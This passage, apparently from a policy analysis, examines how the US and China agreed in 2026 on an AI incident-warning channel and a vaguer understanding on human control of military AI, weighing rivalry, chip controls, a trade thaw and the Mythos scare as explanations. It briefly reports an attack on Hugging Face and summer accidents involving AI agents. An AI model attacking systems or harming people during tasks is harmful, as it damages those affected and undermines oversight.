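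In a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on 10 November, Bessent said that the two governments were building a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of serious AI incidents, according to *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

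### The chip rule and the meeting in Shenzhen

Chinese companies that cannot buy advanced chips can rent time on them in other countries over the internet. On 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to stop this by restricting Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The new controls also targeted smuggling and followed a scandal over Nvidia chips that had allegedly reached China illegally. The restrictions have reportedly slowed work on some Chinese models, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*.

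Three days after the rule, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and later said that no major operation should begin without human involvement.

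These promises differ. Suppose a general approves an attack on an air base and sends a swarm of drones, which pick their own targets once they arrive. The attack would satisfy Bessent's last version, because a human was involved in launching it, but it would break the promise about "any military decisions", because the drones decided what to hit. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, raises the same difficulty and the question of whether a commander would have to confirm each strike.

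Both armed forces have reasons to prefer the narrow version. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that the American war secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to expand the use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says the Chinese military wants AI to make decisions faster than its enemies.

The main problem is that no written statement released after the talks mentions the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes from Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". According to Centrum.cz, the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Xi's remark is compatible with Bessent's version but much more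 general, and the Chinese government has described control of AI in similar words before. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and of "moderate regulations for safety purposes", without giving details.

The understanding therefore covers more than the 2024 nuclear statement but has a weaker basis, because it depends on one American official's account. Bessent may have reported Xi accurately, and the Chinese may have preferred not to publish a military commitment. Or Bessent may have turned a general remark into a specific one. Only a Chinese statement on military decisions could settle this.

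The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next AI dialogue would take place on 27 November, again within the trade consultations. According to a 24 November commentary in the Chinese business publication Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the dialogue was still expected that month. Whether the two sides met is unconfirmed.

Relations then worsened in some respects. On 30 November three American government bodies warned companies about growing risks in China, including prosecution, seizure of assets and travel bans, according to Mediafax's *Confiscări de active, urmăriri penale și interdicții de călătorie*, which relays a Reuters report. The Treasury, which leads the AI talks, did not join the warning. On 4 December a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused Washington of abusing export controls and warned of a "technological iron curtain". Trump was still due to receive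 Xi in Miami in mid-December.

### Rivalry without refusal

The agreement is strong evidence against the idea that rivalry alone prevented a hotline. Trump still believed in a race for a decisive prize, and told reporters after Shenzhen, "Whoever wins SI wins". Bessent told CNBC that human involvement in military operations had "nothing to do with competition". This fits the earlier calculation, in which a measure that gives a rival no help in the race is worth having however valuable victory is.

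The chip dispute did not prevent the agreement either. In 2024 Chinese officials had turned the Geneva talks to export controls, but in 2026 they agreed to a channel after talks that excluded the subject. By September Trump had let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, which may have eased the dispute. But Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the chips, so the concession cannot have been worth much to Beijing.

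The November rule is a harder test because it took away something that Chinese companies were using. In 2024 China suspended nuclear talks over arms sales to Taiwan. But in 2026 Xi met Trump three days after the rule, and the following week the AI dialogue was still scheduled. If China then cancelled it because of the rule, the chip explanation would become much more plausible again, though it would better explain why a dialogue failed than why there was none earlier.

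Rivalry explains why the governments agreed on so little. VOA reports that McGuire, the former official who wants tighter controls, said at a panel discussion that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He expected China to keep competing because it was close enough behind the United States to believe it could catch up.

Beijing may also have been interested for a more self-serving reason. The publicly known accidents of that summer involved American agents, and Bessent wanted each side to warn the other about serious incidents, so China could expect to receive more warnings than it gave. Bessent, however, told CNBC that any AI-based attack came from Chinese models. The attack on Hugging Face contradicts this claim, but if he believed it, each government may have agreed to the channel because it expected the other to do most of the reporting.

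### A change of mind in Washington

The reversal helps explain the turn in American policy in 2025. The same president let the dialogue lapse and then revived it, with some of the same advisers and largely unchanged views. He still opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA reports, and he resisted calls to slow AI down, arguing that China might catch up. His administration's objection to global rules had therefore never ruled out talks with Beijing, but the administration had not wanted them enough to act.

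This partly supports Sullivan's account, since American indifference did cause delay. But it counts against the stronger claim that Trump's election had ended any chance of such measures. A government can abandon indifference much faster than a principle, and the United States abandoned its indifference within weeks of Mythos.

The agreement also weakens the case that the proposals were too vague to adopt. The two governments agreed without publishing a definition of an incident, although more detailed plans existed. In the month of the talks, Godek and Elmgren recommended a standing dialogue modeled on the American and Chinese consultations on safety at sea. Vagueness could still prevent the channel from working, because officials who are unsure what counts as an incident will tend not to report one.

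The agreement is only a weak test of two of the explanations, Chinese distrust of military transparency and secrecy about test results. China had little reason to object to the channel on transparency grounds, because economic officials negotiated it and it required no disclosure about weapons. China's silence about military decisions after Shenzhen is what one would expect if the first explanation were right, but the promise to speed up military crisis communications is some evidence against it. Secrecy about test results was not an obstacle in September because the governments did not agree to exchange any.

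### Seventy-one days

The American announcement on 25 September came 71 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. By comparison, the convention on early notification came 153 days after the Chernobyl accident, and the hotline came 235 days after the Cuban missile crisis. Judged by these intervals, the attack on Hugging Face looks like one of the most effective shocks on record.

The 71-day figure is misleading because it reflects the timing of the next summit more than how alarmed anyone was. Presidents like to announce agreements when they meet, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit had already promised Xi a visit to Washington in the autumn. If the agents had attacked in June, the governments would probably still have announced the channel in September, about 100 days later.

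Mythos is the more likely cause. Before the summit in Beijing, American officials named it as the reason for reviving the idea of a channel. Leaders seem to have acted on what they thought a model could do. There was no crisis like those of the Cold War, with urgent messages delayed or contamination drifting across borders. Xiao found it remarkable that the governments had gone more than two years without an official dialogue, given the pace of AI development and the growing number of incidents.

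The explanation that nothing would happen without a crisis is therefore partly right. A scare came before the change, and the measure that followed was familiar, easy to adopt and harmless to both sides' chances in the race. But the Mythos scare was milder than the theory's usual examples, and it counts as a crisis only under the circular definition.

### The trade thaw

Relations between the two presidents were improving for reasons unrelated to AI. In Beijing they had agreed to build what the White House called a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Both governments also faced a deadline, because the tariff truce and China's suspension of its export controls on rare earths were due to end on 10 November, according to Stanciuc. Each side wanted the September summit to succeed, and a channel for AI incidents was easy to announce.

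Several details fit a general thaw in relations better than they fit fear of Mythos. The same economic officials handled AI and tariffs, and the governments announced the AI channel together with the Board of Trade. Other subjects also moved forward at the same time, which a general thaw could explain but alarm about Mythos can't. The Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November and discussed mutual tariff cuts on about 30 billion dollars of goods from each country, according to World Journal's *川普喊做更多事 川習三會後 美中貿委會農業工作組首開會*. Its working group on farming met in Beijing ten days later.

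It explains less well why AI became a subject of the talks at all. The table compares three periods when relations were fairly good.

| Period | Relations | Shock about AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to November 2024 | Better after the Woodside summit | None that alarmed both governments | One meeting and the nuclear statement, but no channel |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | Truce in the trade war | None | No official dialogue on AI |
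| April to September 2026 | Truce and two summits | Mythos, then Hugging Face | A dialogue and an agreed channel |

Relations were better without a shock in two periods, and only one of them produced anything, a meeting and a statement. The trade truce had lasted about six months when Mythos appeared, and in that time the White House showed no public interest in an AI channel. The thaw was therefore probably not enough by itself. The table includes no shock during a period of bad relations, so it can't show whether the alarm alone would have been enough. China's refusal to take an American call about the balloon in 2023 is a reason to doubt that it would have been.

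The alarm probably explains why American officials wanted AI on the agenda and why the Chinese were willing to discuss it without chips. The thaw probably explains why the two sides were already meeting. It may also explain what Beijing received in return for leaving chips out, since the same negotiators were offering tariff cuts.

If this is right, the dialogue may depend on trade. China could easily suspend an AI dialogue held within the trade consultations along with the consultations themselves. The quarrels of late November and early December are the first strain on the dialogue. If the tariff truce broke down and the dialogue still worked, that would be good evidence that both governments wanted it for its own sake.

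### A commitment short of adoption

By the definition used for the earlier measures, the United States and China had not yet adopted an incident channel in mid-November. They were at step 2 on the scale, because they had written a commitment into matching texts but Bessent still described the channel as under construction. The delay was not yet a sign of failure. The Soviet–American hotline took about ten weeks from signature to service, and the commitment to an AI channel was less than eight weeks old when EconoTimes found that the channel's staffing had not been published. The dialogue had gone a little further, because officials had held one session. The Shenzhen understanding was only at step 1, going by Bessent's account.

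Whether the channel is also a diluted measure depends on the proposal it is compared with. The 2023 workshop proposed a crisis hotline, and the channel would fully meet that proposal if officials in both capitals answered it. The workshop also proposed that governments and companies share incident reports. A channel without a duty to report is a much weaker substitute for that, because each government could choose to use it only when convenient. Yuyuan Tantian's proposed additions, which include deadlines and consequences for silence, would bring the channel closer to incident sharing.

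The Asia Society gives a practical reason to expect the weaker version. It says that leaders who endorse an idea without agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise a response get "a channel rather than a process". The United States had an institute that could test models, but no federal law required developers to report incidents to the officials who would make the call.

As far as is publicly known, the shocks did not lead the two governments to adopt the measures that reveal the most, such as exchanging test results or red teaming jointly. After Mythos, results from tests of hacking ability became more useful to a rival, because they described something closer to a weapon. Sam Bresnick of CSET thought the most realistic aim for November was just a conversation about how each country saw the risks. CSET had proposed such a conversation as an early step in 2020.
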